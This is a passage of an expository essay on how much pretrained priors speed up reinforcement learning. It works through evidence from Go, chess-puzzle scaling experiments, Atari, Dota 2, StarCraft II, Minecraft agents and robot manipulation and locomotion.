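Q is the average result the search has found for the move, P is the probability the network gives it, and N is the number of times the search has tried it. The bonus U therefore steers the search toward moves with a high P and a low N. When a simulation reached a new position, the network estimated the winner and the program updated Q for the moves that had led there. After 1,600 simulations, each move's share of the visits became its probability in a new set, π, which was usually much better than the network's own set, p.

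Training minimised the loss

l = (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖².

z is the actual result of the game and v is the network's prediction of it, so the first term improves the network's judgement of positions. The middle term makes the network's immediate choices resemble what the search found after 1,600 simulations, and the last term keeps the weights small. The improved network then guides the next search, which finds even better moves. Search also made AlphaGo Zero much stronger in matches. The final version had an Elo rating of 5,185 with search and 3,055 without it.

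This gives the network much more to learn from than a single result. GRPO spreads one score over a whole attempt, but AlphaGo Zero had a separate target for each move, so a 150-move game provided 150 corrections as well as a winner. This is similar to having a checker judge each click of a booking, although search only improves on the network's choices and doesn't guarantee correct ones.

*Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay* (2026) argues that relying on a simulator greatly limits the method's generality, and proposes QZero, an algorithm that learns Go without looking ahead in a model of the game. QZero still learns by self-play in a game with exact results, so it removes only one of the special conditions.

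Self-play, in which the program plays against itself, solved the problem of getting a first success. A random player wins about half its games against another random player, so from the first game each result carries close to one bit, the maximum of H(p). If the program had needed to beat Lee Sedol to earn a reward, it would have learned nothing. In self-play, the opponent improves as the program does, so the chance of winning stays near one half. As a safeguard, AlphaGo Zero used a new network to generate games only if it won more than 55% of 400 games against the best network so far. AlphaZero worked without this test.

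AlphaZero's three training runs took 55 hours in total and used almost identical settings. To switch games, the team had to supply the new rules, a way to represent the board and moves, a suitable limit on game length and an adjustment for the typical number of legal moves. *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on RL and games, calls AlphaZero the first program to show that a game player could be both general and strong. It was the algorithm that was general, since DeepMind trained a separate network for each game and skill at chess did not carry over to shogi. Still, RL from scratch mastered new domains within hours, so pretraining is not the only route to rapid spread. RL could spread this quickly because board games offered a ready supply of environments with perfect rules and an equal opponent.

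### Are human priors temporary?

Those who think priors help only temporarily see the move from AlphaGo to AlphaGo Zero as part of a general pattern, in which developers first train a system to imitate people and then add RL, as they now do with reasoning models, and eventually find a way to skip the imitation. Silver and Hassabis (2017) encouraged such hopes in *AlphaGo Zero* when they wrote that the program was "no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge".

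Silver and Sutton (2025) make a broader version of this argument in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. David Silver led the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton co-wrote a standard textbook on RL. They think that human data in mathematics, coding and science has nearly run out as a source of improvement, and that data from agents' own experience will eventually dwarf it. Imitation can also pass on mistakes. They suggest that a system trained on human reasoning from 300 years ago might have approached a physical problem in Newtonian terms, and would have had to test ideas against the world to get beyond them. They propose rewards based on measurable consequences, such as exam results for a tutoring program or heart rate and sleep for a health assistant.

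In Silver and Sutton's own evidence, priors matter more than the slogan suggests. AlphaProof, DeepMind's program for formal mathematics, started with about 100,000 human proofs and then generated 100 million more through experience. Silver and Sutton also concede that the game-playing systems "did not leap the gap" from closed problems with precise rewards to open-ended ones. They credit human data with giving language models their breadth, and want to combine that breadth with AlphaZero's ability to discover things for itself.

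The main reply is that language tasks lack the conditions that let programs learn Go from scratch. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, note that language models choose among an enormous number of actions and that a random policy almost never earns a reward. A Go player has at most 362 options per move, and even random play produces a finished game that one side wins. Random tokens practically never form a correct proof or a working program, and adding an equally bad opponent doesn't help, because comparing two nonsensical outputs doesn't produce a winner.

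This reply holds for current methods, though a better algorithm could weaken it. Even then, the Go results are consistent with the claim that priors save time. They show that a head start saves little time when the program can play millions of games in a few days. If each attempt takes an hour or wears out a robot, the same head start could save years.

### Chess players trained like language models

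If RL on language models has to start from a prior, the practical question is how good that prior needs to be. Shen and colleagues studied this with chess, where they could check every move and repeat training many times. They wanted a small-scale version of the usual training sequence for language models, not a strong chess program.

Their models had between 5 million and 1 billion parameters and used the design of the Qwen3 language models. Each move was four tokens from a vocabulary of 81, giving the piece, the square it leaves, the square it reaches and a marker for special cases such as check. The team pretrained the models to predict the next token in human games from the website Lichess, using up to 52 billion tokens. They removed any game that passed through a position used in later training or testing.

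SFT then taught the models to reason in chess moves instead of words. Each of the 33,000 training puzzles listed several possible continuations, followed by the best one. A pretrained model generated the continuations, and a checker such as Stockfish picked the best.

The team used GRPO for RL, with eight attempts at each puzzle. The reward was 1 if the model found every move of the solution and 0 otherwise. Most runs lasted 1,000 to 5,000 steps of 256 puzzles each, or about 2 to 10 million attempts.

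Shen and colleagues fitted their results from 36 combinations of model size and amount of pretraining with the formula

R = f(L) + g(N, T) × (log₁₀ C_RL − log₁₀ C_ref).

R is the share of test puzzles that the model solves at the first attempt. L is its pretraining loss, which measures how badly it predicts human games it has not seen. N is the number of parameters, T is the number of pretraining tokens, and C_RL is the amount of computing used for RL. C_ref is a fixed reference amount of 10²⁰ arithmetic operations. So f is the score at the reference amount, and g is the gain from each tenfold increase in RL computing.

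Both parts depended on pretraining. Models with a lower loss scored higher after RL, and the rank correlation between loss and score strengthened from −0.93 at a small amount of RL to −0.99 at the reference amount. Under the fitted f, reducing the loss from 0.55 to 0.50 raises the predicted score from about 14% to 24%. The slope g rose with the logarithm of the number of pretraining tokens (correlation 0.84). Pretraining on ten times as many tokens added a little under 2 percentage points to the gain from each tenfold increase in RL. Larger models also improved slightly faster.

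The formula predicted runs left out of the fit with a typical error of about 2 percentage points. When the team left out every run with the largest fitted model (680 million parameters), the error on those runs rose to about 5 points.

These results support the claim that a better prior makes RL faster, and they count somewhat against the view that priors matter only at the start. For the 20-million-parameter model, the team ran RL long enough to estimate where performance would level off. The estimated ceilings ranged from 12% to 47% of puzzles and were higher with better pretraining. In AlphaGo Zero's case, however, leaving out human games did not visibly hurt final performance.

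The training method is a more likely explanation for the difference than the game itself, since AlphaZero mastered chess starting from random play. Shen and colleagues' models learned only from whether they succeeded or failed at each puzzle, without tree search to correct each move or an equally matched opponent. They were also far too weak to be held back by the limits of human play. Every RL run began from a pretrained and fine-tuned model, so the experiment doesn't show how well RL from scratch would have done on the same puzzles.

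### Dividing the computing, and what RL changes

This comparison, unlike most, counts the compute for pretraining and RL against the same budget. For the 20-million-parameter model, the best share of compute for RL grew from 5% to 32% as the total budget increased. The fitted formula puts the best share at about 20% for a model with 50 million parameters and 28% for one with 680 million. If RL starts early on a small budget, the model is still too weak for RL to work well, but as the budget grows, further pretraining helps less and less and RL becomes the better use of additional compute. The predicted score changes little around the best split, so the upward trend is more reliable than the exact percentages.

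The team compared the probabilities a model gave to moves before and after RL. On easy puzzles, RL mostly strengthened correct moves that were already among the model's three most likely. On hard puzzles, it more often raised a correct move from below 5% probability into the top three, but it also more often strengthened a wrong move that was already likely while the correct move stayed outside the top three. In one hard puzzle, the pretrained model gave about 95% of the probability to a wrong move. SFT spread the probability out, and after 750 steps of RL the correct move ranked first, although another wrong move remained likely.

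The model still occasionally plays a correct move that has a probability of 3%, so even the discoveries on hard puzzles fit the idea that RL selects from what pretraining has made possible. RL also strengthened some mistakes, possibly because GRPO makes no correction when all eight attempts at a puzzle fail. Habits that work on easier puzzles can then persist on puzzles where they are wrong.

This mixture helps explain why RL raised the score for a single attempt much more than pass@16, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts succeeds. For the larger models, pass@16 stayed nearly flat and sometimes fell slightly. Researchers dispute whether the same pattern holds in language models trained on mathematics. RL also widened the models' written-out search without deepening it. The models proposed better moves and chose better among them, but still struggled with continuations of more than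 five moves. This is a reason for caution about agency, because long tasks depend on planning many steps ahead.

Shen and colleagues repeated the scaling test in mathematics with a language model of about 1 billion parameters. They saved 14 versions of it at points between 10 billion and 200 billion tokens of pretraining, then gave each the same SFT on worked solutions and the same RL on about 25,000 problems. The versions with more pretraining again improved faster during RL and scored higher after it. This result makes it less likely that the pattern is specific to chess, but it can't confirm the whole formula because they tested only one model size.

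Frontier language models are far larger than the models in the experiment, and the best division of computing could be different for them. Chess puzzles also have a single correct solution that a program can check exactly, and solving them takes no knowledge of the wider world. The formula applies only before scores level off. On the easiest puzzles, the stronger models were already close to their limit and gained little from more RL.

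## Video games: Atari, Dota 2, StarCraft II and Minecraft

Video games resemble ordinary computer work more than Go does. The program sees a screen, presses buttons and may take thousands of actions before it gets a reward, and it usually can't try a move and take it back. Researchers have trained agents for several of these games both with and without a prior. In Minecraft, one team trained both kinds of agent with the same controls and rewards, which gives the cleanest comparison.

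### Atari from scratch

DQN, short for deep Q-network, is the DeepMind program that made Atari games a standard test of RL. Its network looks at the screen and estimates Q(s, a), the total future reward to expect after action a in situation s. The program then mostly picks the action with the highest estimate. Training moves Q(s, a) towards

r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)

where r is the reward just received, s′ is the next situation and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. The factor γ is slightly below 1 and makes distant rewards count for less. An estimate can improve only once the estimate for the following screen has improved, so learning is slow when rewards are rare.

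DeepMind started each network from random weights and trained it on 200 million frames of one game. At 60 frames a second, that is about 925 hours, or 39 days, of continuous play. *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2021) reports that the people whose scores serve as the human standard had practised for two hours.

Each game had its own network, so learning one game did not help with the next. Even small changes within a game hurt performance. *Generalization and Regularization in DQN* (2018) tested DQN on alternative modes and difficulty levels of the games it had learned, and found that it had overfitted to the mode used in training. Regularization, which discourages a network from memorising, produced features that were easier to fine-tune for the other modes. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and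 colleagues, 2025) tested simplified versions of the games. People coped with these, but the RL agents' scores fell sharply, apparently because the agents had relied on shortcuts that no longer worked. Transfer between different games is much harder than transfer between the variants of a single game used in these tests.

### EfficientZero and its imagined practice

EfficientZero, a program by Ye and colleagues, started from random weights and learned each of 26 Atari games from 400,000 frames, or just under two hours of play. On a scale where random play scores 0% and human play scores 100%, its median score was 109%, compared with 96% for DQN, which used 500 times as much data.

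EfficientZero descends from AlphaZero but learns its own model of the game instead of being given the rules. Before each action it runs 50 simulations in that model. It also searches again from past positions using its improved network. The published settings imply about 31 million training samples drawn from 100,000 real decisions, so the program reused each decision about 300 times. It ran a new search for nearly all of these samples. Those searches add up to at least 1.5 billion simulated steps, or about 15,000 for every real one, and the two hours of game time don't include them.

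This required a good model. EfficientZero trains the model by comparing its prediction of the next situation with what came next. Each comparison involves at least several hundred numbers, whereas the reward is a single number. Without this extra training, the median score fell from 109% to 34%. So prediction may account for much of what an RL program learns, even without pretraining.

The median does not show how badly EfficientZero did in some games. It beat the human score in 14 of the 26. In Breakout it scored 414 points and the human scored 31, but in Private Eye, where rewards are rare, it scored 97 and the human scored 69,571. *Bigger, Better, Faster* (2023) presents a later program, BBF, which after two hours of play roughly matches DQN's performance after 256 hours. When the paper was published, no program had reached human level in all 26 games without far more data.

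Better algorithms therefore cut the practice needed for a typical Atari game about 500-fold without any prior. This weakens the form of the argument for faster agency that assumes RL from scratch will always need 200 million frames. The better algorithms help less outside games, because a program can practise in a learned model of its environment only if it can make that model accurate.

### How much prior knowledge is worth to people

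In the experiment by Dubey and colleagues, hiding every visual cue about objects made people about eleven times slower. DQN had about 460 times as much practice as the human Atari players. As a rough estimate, if knowledge of objects also speeds people up elevenfold in Atari, other prior knowledge and better learning account for the remaining factor of about 40.

This estimate is rough, because time to finish one game and hours of practice at many games are different measures. But like EfficientZero's results, it suggests that priors explain only part of the gap between people and early RL.

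### Reusing an earlier agent

A prior can also come from another RL agent. In *Reincarnating Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues trained a DQN "teacher" on ten Atari games for 400 million frames each, then gave a new "student" network only 10 million, or about 46 hours of play. A student trained from scratch reached about 39% of the teacher's score, while one trained with the team's QDagger method exceeded the teacher's score within the 10 million frames.

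QDagger first trains the student on the teacher's last million recorded steps, using both imitation and ordinary Q-learning. The student then plays for itself, and the teacher's choices correct it in the situations it reaches. The weight on imitation shrinks to zero by 6 million frames, so the student can do better than the teacher.

The other ways of using the same teacher worked less well. Pretraining on the teacher's recorded play reached about half the teacher's score, and further play added little. Two other methods collapsed when the teacher's help ended. Another, which let the teacher play the opening part of each episode, did no better than starting from scratch. All of these students had the same teacher, so the benefit of prior knowledge depends heavily on how training transfers it.

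The reduction in training was also smaller when the student had a better design. A student with a newer network and a stronger algorithm needed 50 million frames to nearly match what it achieved from scratch in 100 million. QDagger reduces the training needed to replace an agent. But every teacher had already learned the same game as its student, so these experiments don't show that an agent for one game helps with another.

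### Dota 2 and StarCraft II

OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions at the team game Dota 2 in 2019, started from random weights and trained without human replays. OpenAI estimated that it played the equivalent of about 45,000 years of Dota 2 over ten months. But Agarwal and colleagues recount that when the design changed, the team used "surgery" to move the trained weights into the new version of the network instead of restarting, so later versions kept what earlier ones had learned.

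AlphaStar first learned to imitate people from about 971,000 StarCraft II replays. Imitation alone made it better than 84% of ranked players, and RL raised that to above 99.8%. During RL, DeepMind also penalised the policy for moving away from the imitation network and rewarded it for following opening strategies from human games. When DeepMind removed only the human data, AlphaStar lost most of its rating.

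The 200 years of play in LeCun's list are for a single AlphaStar agent, but AlphaStar trained a whole league of agents against one another. StarCraft II and Dota 2 are also different games, so the gap between those 200 years and OpenAI Five's 45,000 can't simply be credited to human replays. AlphaStar's RL still ran for more than a month on Google's TPU chips, and Agarwal and colleagues estimate that repeating it would cost several million dollars.

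OpenAI Five could learn without replays partly because people had built knowledge into its task. OpenAI gave it partial rewards for things like gold, kills and damage to buildings, limited the choice of characters, and scripted some decisions, such as which items to buy. With frequent rewards, even a nearly random player soon learns something. Replays helped AlphaStar because its main reward was for winning, and a random player is unlikely to stumble on the long sequence of buildings and units that a good StarCraft strategy requires.

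### Minecraft with and without video pretraining

Minecraft places the player in a large, randomly generated world made of blocks. To get a diamond, a player has to cut wood, make a crafting table and a wooden pickaxe, mine stone for a stone pickaxe, smelt iron for an iron pickaxe, and then dig deep underground. Experienced players take about 20 minutes, or 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions at 20 a second.

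The internet holds a great deal of Minecraft video, but the videos don't record which keys the player pressed. Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022), in *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, solved this problem in stages:

1. They paid people to play and recorded their actions, then used 1,962 hours of this to train a model that works out the action from the frames before and after it. It identified key presses with 91% accuracy. Seeing what happens next makes this much easier than predicting what a player will do.
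2. They collected about 270,000 hours of web video and filtered it down to about 70,000 usable hours. The model then labelled every frame with a likely action.
3. They trained a policy to imitate the labelled video, which took nine days on 720 GPUs.
4. They fine-tuned the policy with RL to make a diamond pickaxe within ten minutes, rewarding each item on the way.

After imitation alone, the policy could chop trees and occasionally make a crafting table. It made 0.19 tables an hour, while the hired players made 5.44.

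The RL stage lasted about 1.3 million episodes, or 14 billion frames. At 20 frames a second, that is roughly 194,000 hours, or 22 years, of play, which is nearly three times the length of the filtered video. This suggests that RL can still need a lot of practice after pretraining.

Without pretraining, the policy started from random weights, earned almost no reward during RL, and never learned to collect logs reliably. Baker and colleagues attribute this to an extreme version of the ticket program's problem. To cut a log, the player must hold the attack button for 60 consecutive steps, even when already facing a tree. A policy that presses the button with probability 1/2 at each step succeeds with probability (1/2)^60, or about one in 10^18.

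With RL, the pretrained policy learned everything up to mining iron ore and making a furnace, but it never learned to smelt the iron. Baker and colleagues think it was too unlikely to try smelting, even with the materials in hand. They then fine-tuned the pretrained policy on videos of the first minutes of new games before starting RL. The fine-tuning alone produced no new skills, although the policy made 2.5 times as many crafting tables. After RL, the total reward was about 25, compared with about 13 without the fine-tuning. The final agent obtained an iron pickaxe in over 80% of episodes, a diamond in almost 20% and a diamond pickaxe in 2.5%. People with the same goal and time limit managed 57%, 15% and 12%.

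This strongly supports the idea that RL needs a starting policy that sometimes succeeds. A modest change in how often the policy did basic things determined whether RL got stuck halfway. The penalty for moving away from the pretrained policy also mattered. Without it, the agent learned to make planks and tables but lost later skills, such as making a pickaxe, before it could earn any reward from them. Its progress stalled after 100,000 episodes.

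### Diamonds without human data

About seven months after VPT, DreamerV3 found diamonds after starting from random weights. In *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025) trained it ten times, and every run found at least one diamond within 100 million steps. Each run took nine days on one GPU.

DreamerV3 trains a world model, a network that predicts what will happen after each action, and improves its policy inside those predictions. For every real step, it replays 32 old ones and imagines about 15 steps onward from each. Over 100 million real steps, that makes about 48 billion imagined steps, or 76 years of play at Minecraft's normal speed of 20 steps a second. The real steps come to about 58 days at that speed, although the paper gives "about 100 days". As in EfficientZero, much of the learning came from prediction. On a set of 14 other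 tasks, DreamerV3 depended more on learning to reconstruct what it saw than on learning from rewards.

Finding one diamond during training is much easier than finding diamonds reliably. An earlier version of the work, *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), reports that the agent succeeded in 0.4% of episodes at the end of training, with each episode lasting up to 30 minutes.

DreamerV3 also played an easier game. It could craft an item with one command, whereas VPT had to drag materials around a menu with the mouse. Blocks broke faster, so it did not have to hold a button for hundreds of steps, and it received its inventory as a list of numbers. With these controls, older algorithms also made progress from scratch. IMPALA, a standard one, earned an average reward of 7.1 and DreamerV3 earned 9.1, with one point for each of 12 items on the way to the diamond. VPT's unpretrained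 agent had failed at the first of these items. The algorithms and inputs differed too, but the easier controls probably explain much of the difference, because the agent no longer had to make 60 button presses by chance.

### Learning from recordings alone

Dreamer 4 uses the ordinary mouse and keyboard again, but never practises in the real game. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, trained it on 2,541 hours of play that the VPT project had recorded from hired players. They first trained a world model on the recordings, then taught a policy to imitate the players, and finally improved the policy with RL inside the world model. The RL stage used rewards that the world model had learned to predict from events marked in the recordings.

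In 1,000 test games of 60 minutes each, Dreamer 4 got a stone pickaxe more than 90% of the time, an iron pickaxe 29% of the time and a diamond 0.7% of the time. It followed a fixed list of instructions for which item to get next, so it did not have to plan the sequence itself. RL in the world model improved on imitation at every stage, with the largest gains at the hardest ones.

| System | Human play used | Own play in the real game | Controls | Episode length | Episodes with a diamond |
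|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VPT with RL | about 70,000 hours of video, plus 1,962 hours with recorded actions | about 194,000 hours | mouse and keyboard | 10 minutes | almost 20% |
| DreamerV3 | none | about 1,400 hours | simplified | up to 30 minutes | 0.4% |
| Dreamer 4 | 2,541 hours with recorded actions | none | mouse and keyboard | 60 minutes | 0.7% |

DreamerV3, which started from scratch, used about 1/140 as much play in the real game as the pretrained VPT. This doesn't show that pretraining slowed learning, because VPT found diamonds about 50 times as often per episode, in a third of the time and with harder controls, and DreamerV3 did nearly all of its practice in its own learned simulation of the game. Only the comparison between VPT with and without pretraining isolates the effect of the prior. In that comparison, pretraining took the agent from near-total failure to finding diamonds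 at a human-level rate.

Hafner and colleagues write that Dreamer 4 outperforms VPT's imitation-only agent with 100 times less data. That ratio counts all 270,000 hours of video that the VPT team found, but the team trained its policy on only about 70,000 of them, so the ratio is closer to 28. The comparison also leaves out VPT's RL stage, after which VPT found diamonds far more often than Dreamer 4 does. Practice in the real game evidently taught VPT a great deal more, but such practice is slow or dangerous for robots and many other uses, which is why Hafner and colleagues tried to do without it.

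### Agents built on language models

The priors described so far came from the game the agent would play. For agency to spread quickly, a general prior would have to help in games the agent has never seen. DeepMind's SIMA 2, announced in November 2025, attempts this. It uses Gemini, Google's general language and vision model, to read the screen, reason about an instruction in words and operate a virtual keyboard and mouse. DeepMind trained it on recordings of people playing a range of 3D games, with descriptions of what they were doing.

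DeepMind then tested SIMA 2 in games left out of its training, including the Viking survival game ASKA and MineDojo, a research version of Minecraft. It carried out more instructions in these games than its predecessor, SIMA 1. Most of the instructions were short tasks, such as finding or gathering something, which are much easier than playing a new game through to the end. DeepMind says SIMA 2 still has a short memory and struggles with precise control and long tasks with many steps. Still, it clearly brings some general competence to a new game, whereas a DQN agent could do nothing useful in one before training on it.

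SIMA 2 can also keep learning in a new game without further human demonstrations. Gemini proposes tasks and scores the attempts, which become training data for the next version. If this works widely, developers would no longer need to write a separate reward for each game, which would remove one of the main delays in reaching a new domain. With this method, progress depends on how accurately Gemini can judge an attempt from the screen.

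The Dreamer 4 experiments include a more controlled test of a general prior. Hafner and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 3, a smaller Google model that handles text and images, to imitate the same recorded Minecraft play. The fine-tuned model did better than a network trained from scratch on those recordings, and made an iron pickaxe in 11% of episodes. But a policy built on Dreamer 4's world model, which had learned from a few thousand hours of Minecraft, did better still before any RL, even though Gemma 3's broad training on text and images had used far more data and computing.

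The world model itself carried over well to unfamiliar places. Minecraft has two further realms, the Nether and the End, with different landscapes, blocks and colours. In one test, the model watched video from all of the realms but learned which actions the players took only in the ordinary one. Its predictions of the effects of actions in the other two were still 76% to 80% as accurate, depending on the measure, as those of a model that had seen the actions everywhere. Nobody tested whether a policy could use these predictions to reach a goal there. In an earlier trial, a model that had seen no video of the Nether predicted it poorly, which suggests a limit to how well the model carries over.

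## Robots: grasping, walking and handling objects

A program learning an Atari game can play weeks of game time overnight. A robot arm makes one attempt every few seconds at best, somebody may have to put the objects back afterwards, and a clumsy policy can damage the arm. Reducing the number of attempts therefore matters more for robots than for games. Pretraining makes many attempts unnecessary, but some of the largest reductions came from better algorithms and from people who helped during training.

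### The price of starting without a prior

*QT-Opt* (Kalashnikov, Irpan and colleagues, 2018) trained seven robot arms at Google to pick objects out of a bin. The program was given a camera image and received a reward of 1 if the gripper held something above a set height at the end, minus a small penalty for each step. Like DQN, it learned to estimate Q(s, a), the reward to expect after taking action a in state s. A gripper can move in any direction by any amount, so the program could not compare every possible movement. Instead, it drew 64 movements at random, kept the six with the highest estimates, drew 64 more that resembled those six, and took the best.

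The robot arms made 580,000 attempts to grasp objects, which took about 800 robot hours over four months. A policy trained on recordings of these attempts picked up objects it had never seen 87% of the time. Another 28,000 attempts, which the policy made while still training, raised this to 96%. So less than 5% more practice removed over two thirds of the failures. Kalashnikov and colleagues think these attempts helped because they revealed grasps that the policy had wrongly predicted would work.

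Random movements would hardly ever have lifted anything, so the team first controlled the arms with a simple script that reached for objects in a roughly sensible way and succeeded 15% to 30% of the time. The learned policy took over once it succeeded half the time. At a pass rate of 15% to 30%, a success-or-failure reward carries 0.6 to 0.9 bits, out of a maximum of 1. The network had no prior, but the human knowledge in the script partly substituted for one.

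OpenAI limited wear on its hardware by training in simulation. In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) used ordinary software to work out which faces to turn, so they only had to train the hand to turn them without dropping the cube. Training took about 13,000 simulated years (LeCun's list has 10,000), which the team fitted into several months by using 64 GPUs and 920 machines with 32 processor cores each. In ten trials on the real hand, using a cube with built-in sensors, the best policy completed 15 face turns 60% of the time and 26, the most that any scrambled cube requires, 20% of the time. With cameras alone, the rates were 20% and zero.

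Much of the training went into bridging the gap between simulation and reality. No simulator reproduces a cube's friction and springiness exactly, so the team trained the policy in many slightly different simulated worlds and widened the differences whenever the policy performed well. A policy trained this way for two weeks, on a quarter of the usual hardware, made about four moves on the real hand before failing, while the one trained for months made 27. The longer-trained policy had also learned to adjust during a trial, and in simulation it became faster over the first few moves as it adapted to a particular cube.

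Even this project seldom started from scratch. Restarting would have taken weeks or months, so when Akkaya and colleagues wanted a different network, they first trained the new one to imitate the old one. OpenAI Five's developers had avoided restarts in a similar way.

### Walking in twenty minutes

Smith, Kostrikov and Levine (2022), in *A Walk in the Park*, trained a physical four-legged robot to walk within 20 minutes, starting from random weights. They repeated this on grass, soft mulch and a hiking trail. Each run used about 20,000 samples. An earlier controller for the same model of robot used 1.2 billion simulated samples, 60,000 times as many, but a single training run prepared it for many kinds of terrain.

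The algorithm already existed. It updated its estimates up to 20 times for each new sample, compared with once in older programs, and used a form of normalisation that keeps training stable with so many updates. EfficientZero similarly needed less practice in Atari because it learned more from each real step. Using a program based on Dreamer's world model, the same type of robot learned to walk in about an hour.

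The team had also made the problem easier. Each joint could move only within a narrow range around a standing pose, and Smith and colleagues found that learning depended on this limit. After early trials on the real robot, they changed the pose so that the robot failed less often. The reward depended on forward speed at every moment, so the robot got some reward even for stumbling forward and didn't have to succeed by chance before it could start learning. A separate learned policy reset it after falls.

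Robots were slow to learn walking mostly because of the algorithms and the set-up, and researchers fixed this without pretraining on large datasets. This counts against the first premise of the argument for faster agency. If a robot can learn to move its body from scratch in 20 minutes, having to acquire that knowledge cannot be what makes RL slow in general.

### One or two hours with a human helper

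A robot learning to handle objects gets fewer of these easy early rewards, because most random movements achieve nothing. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) addresses this with HIL-SERL, a system in which a person watches the robot and takes over with a 3D mouse when it gets stuck. The system learned twelve tasks, including pushing a memory card into its slot, fitting a car dashboard with two arms and whipping a block out of a Jenga tower. Eleven tasks took between 1 and 2.5 hours each to learn, and threading a timing belt over its pulleys took 6. Every finished policy succeeded in all 100 of its test trials.

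HIL-SERL uses several modest sources of prior knowledge. Its vision network was pretrained on ordinary photographs. For most tasks, a person also recorded 20 to 30 demonstrations. Half of each training batch came from human data and half from the robot's own attempts. Another network, trained on examples that took about five minutes to collect, classified each attempt as a success or failure.

Luo and colleagues removed human data from training on three tasks. Without demonstrations or corrections, the success rate was 0% on all three. With 200 demonstrations but no corrections, the robot learned to flip an object in a pan every time, but it inserted the memory card in only 48% of trials and never fitted the dashboard. A correction helps more than a demonstration because it comes where the current policy fails. In effect, the person making corrections raises the pass rate during training.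 That person intervened less as the policy improved, and eventually not at all.

RL was also needed. Imitation alone had an average success rate of 49.7%, in most cases with as many episodes and corrections as RL. Its successful attempts took 9.6 seconds on average, compared with 5.4 seconds after RL.

These training times are very short, but each run teaches only one skill. To assemble a whole IKEA shelf, the team had to train three policies and join them with scripted movements. Someone also has to place the cameras, train the success detector, arrange a way to reset the scene and stay with the robot while it learns.

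### What small priors save

The smallest priors cover only the robot's own body and no task. Fan, Cramariuc and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining in Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning for Locomotion*, let simulated robots explore how they could move and trained a network on 7 million of the recorded steps for each robot. The network learned to predict which action would produce a given small change in posture. They then built this network into the policies for nine tasks, such as climbing, crouching and jumping, on two four-legged robots and a humanoid.

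On average, RL then needed 36.2% fewer rounds of training to come within 10% of the final performance of an identical network that started with random weights. But that network is about four times as large as the one researchers normally use, and slower to train. Going by the averages, the pretrained network needed about 30% fewer rounds than the normal one, and on two of the nine tasks the normal network learned faster. Fan and colleagues found that pretraining on 70,000 steps or fewer was worse than no pretraining.

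Demonstrations of the task itself save far more. Kernbach, Elsheikh and colleagues (2026), in *Actor-Critic Pretraining for Proximal Policy Optimization*, compared several starting points on 15 simulated tasks. The demonstrations came from an RL agent whose training they had stopped at 65% of the target score. Their best method reached the target with 86.1% fewer steps than RL from scratch. A one-legged hopper, for example, needed 31,000 steps instead of 588,000.

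This average covers only six of the 15 tasks. On the other nine, the pretrained policies reached the target in 49,000 to 111,000 steps, but RL from scratch had not reached it after a million, so the exact saving is unknown. The step count includes the demonstrations but not the expert's training, so it is closer to Taylor and Stone's "target task time" than to their "total time".

### Starting from a policy that half works

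Jump-Start RL is one of several ways to build on an existing policy without retraining it directly. The old policy starts each attempt and the learner finishes it, with the old policy handing over earlier as training goes on. This resembles training the ticket program on half-finished bookings. Its results have been mixed. It did no better than starting from scratch when Agarwal and colleagues tried it on Atari, and it did poorly on the household tasks described below.

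Residual RL keeps the old policy and learns a small adjustment to each of its movements, so it can't fix a policy that is far from right. In tests by Luo and colleagues, it succeeded 97% of the time at flipping an object in a pan but never at the memory card or dashboard tasks. They attribute the failures to the underlying imitation policy, since imitation does badly on tasks that need such precision.

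*Res-HIL* (2026) adds human corrections to residual RL, starting from a policy trained on only 20 demonstrations. It was tested on three insertion tasks and two cable tasks, and its success rate was 100% on three of the five and 92% on the harder cable task. With the same training budget, HIL-SERL, which uses human corrections but no pretrained policy, reached 90%, 30% and 10% on the insertion tasks. Longer training raised these to 100%, 94% and 84%, but HIL-SERL never succeeded on a cable task. ResFiT, a residual method without human corrections, rarely or never succeeded on any of the five. The pretrained policy and the human corrections therefore each made a large difference, but neither alone was enough for the cable tasks.

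### RL on large robot models

A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. Developers train these models to imitate demonstrations of many tasks, often starting from a model that already handles text and images. The resulting models are the robot equivalent of pretrained language models, and the clearest prediction from the argument for faster agency is about them.

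In *FLaRe*, Hu, Hendrix and colleagues (2024) began with SPOC, a model of this type that had learned household tasks by imitating efficient routes through simulated houses. They trained it further on one task at a time with PPO, a standard policy-gradient algorithm, and rewarded it only for completing the task. The table gives success rates in simulated houses that the model had not seen.

| Task | Imitation only | After RL | RL from scratch, same reward | RL from scratch, hand-designed reward |
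|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find an object | 55% | 85% | 14.5% | 85.5% |
| Pick up an object | 90% | 92% | 0% | 90% |
| Visit the rooms of a house | 40.5% | 70% | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| Find and fetch an object | 14% | 67% | 0% | 0% |

The from-scratch runs with the same reward trained for two to three times as many steps. For finding objects, RL from scratch eventually matched the pretrained model, but only with a reward that experts had designed for the task and after 300 million steps, more than 15 times as many as the pretrained model took. For fetching, RL from scratch made no progress however long it trained, but the imitation policy's 14% was a high enough starting point for RL to improve on.

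Hand-designed rewards also slow the spread to new tasks because, as Hu and colleagues point out, each one takes a researcher considerable effort. If a pretrained model can learn from a bare test of success, a new task needs only that test and an instruction. They tried this with three tasks that SPOC had never learned, such as finding the largest apple or something to sit on, and reached success rates of 71% to 92%. RL from scratch with the same simple reward reached 57% on the type of task that includes finding the largest apple, so pretraining helped much less there than it did with fetching. The model also adapted to a different robot, with another camera and no arm, and found objects 72% of the time, compared with 44% when trained from scratch.

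All of this training took place in simulation, and the policies then ran in a real apartment without further training. The robot found objects there in 94% of trials, compared with 50% before RL. The approach works less well for liquids and soft materials, because simulators reproduce them badly.

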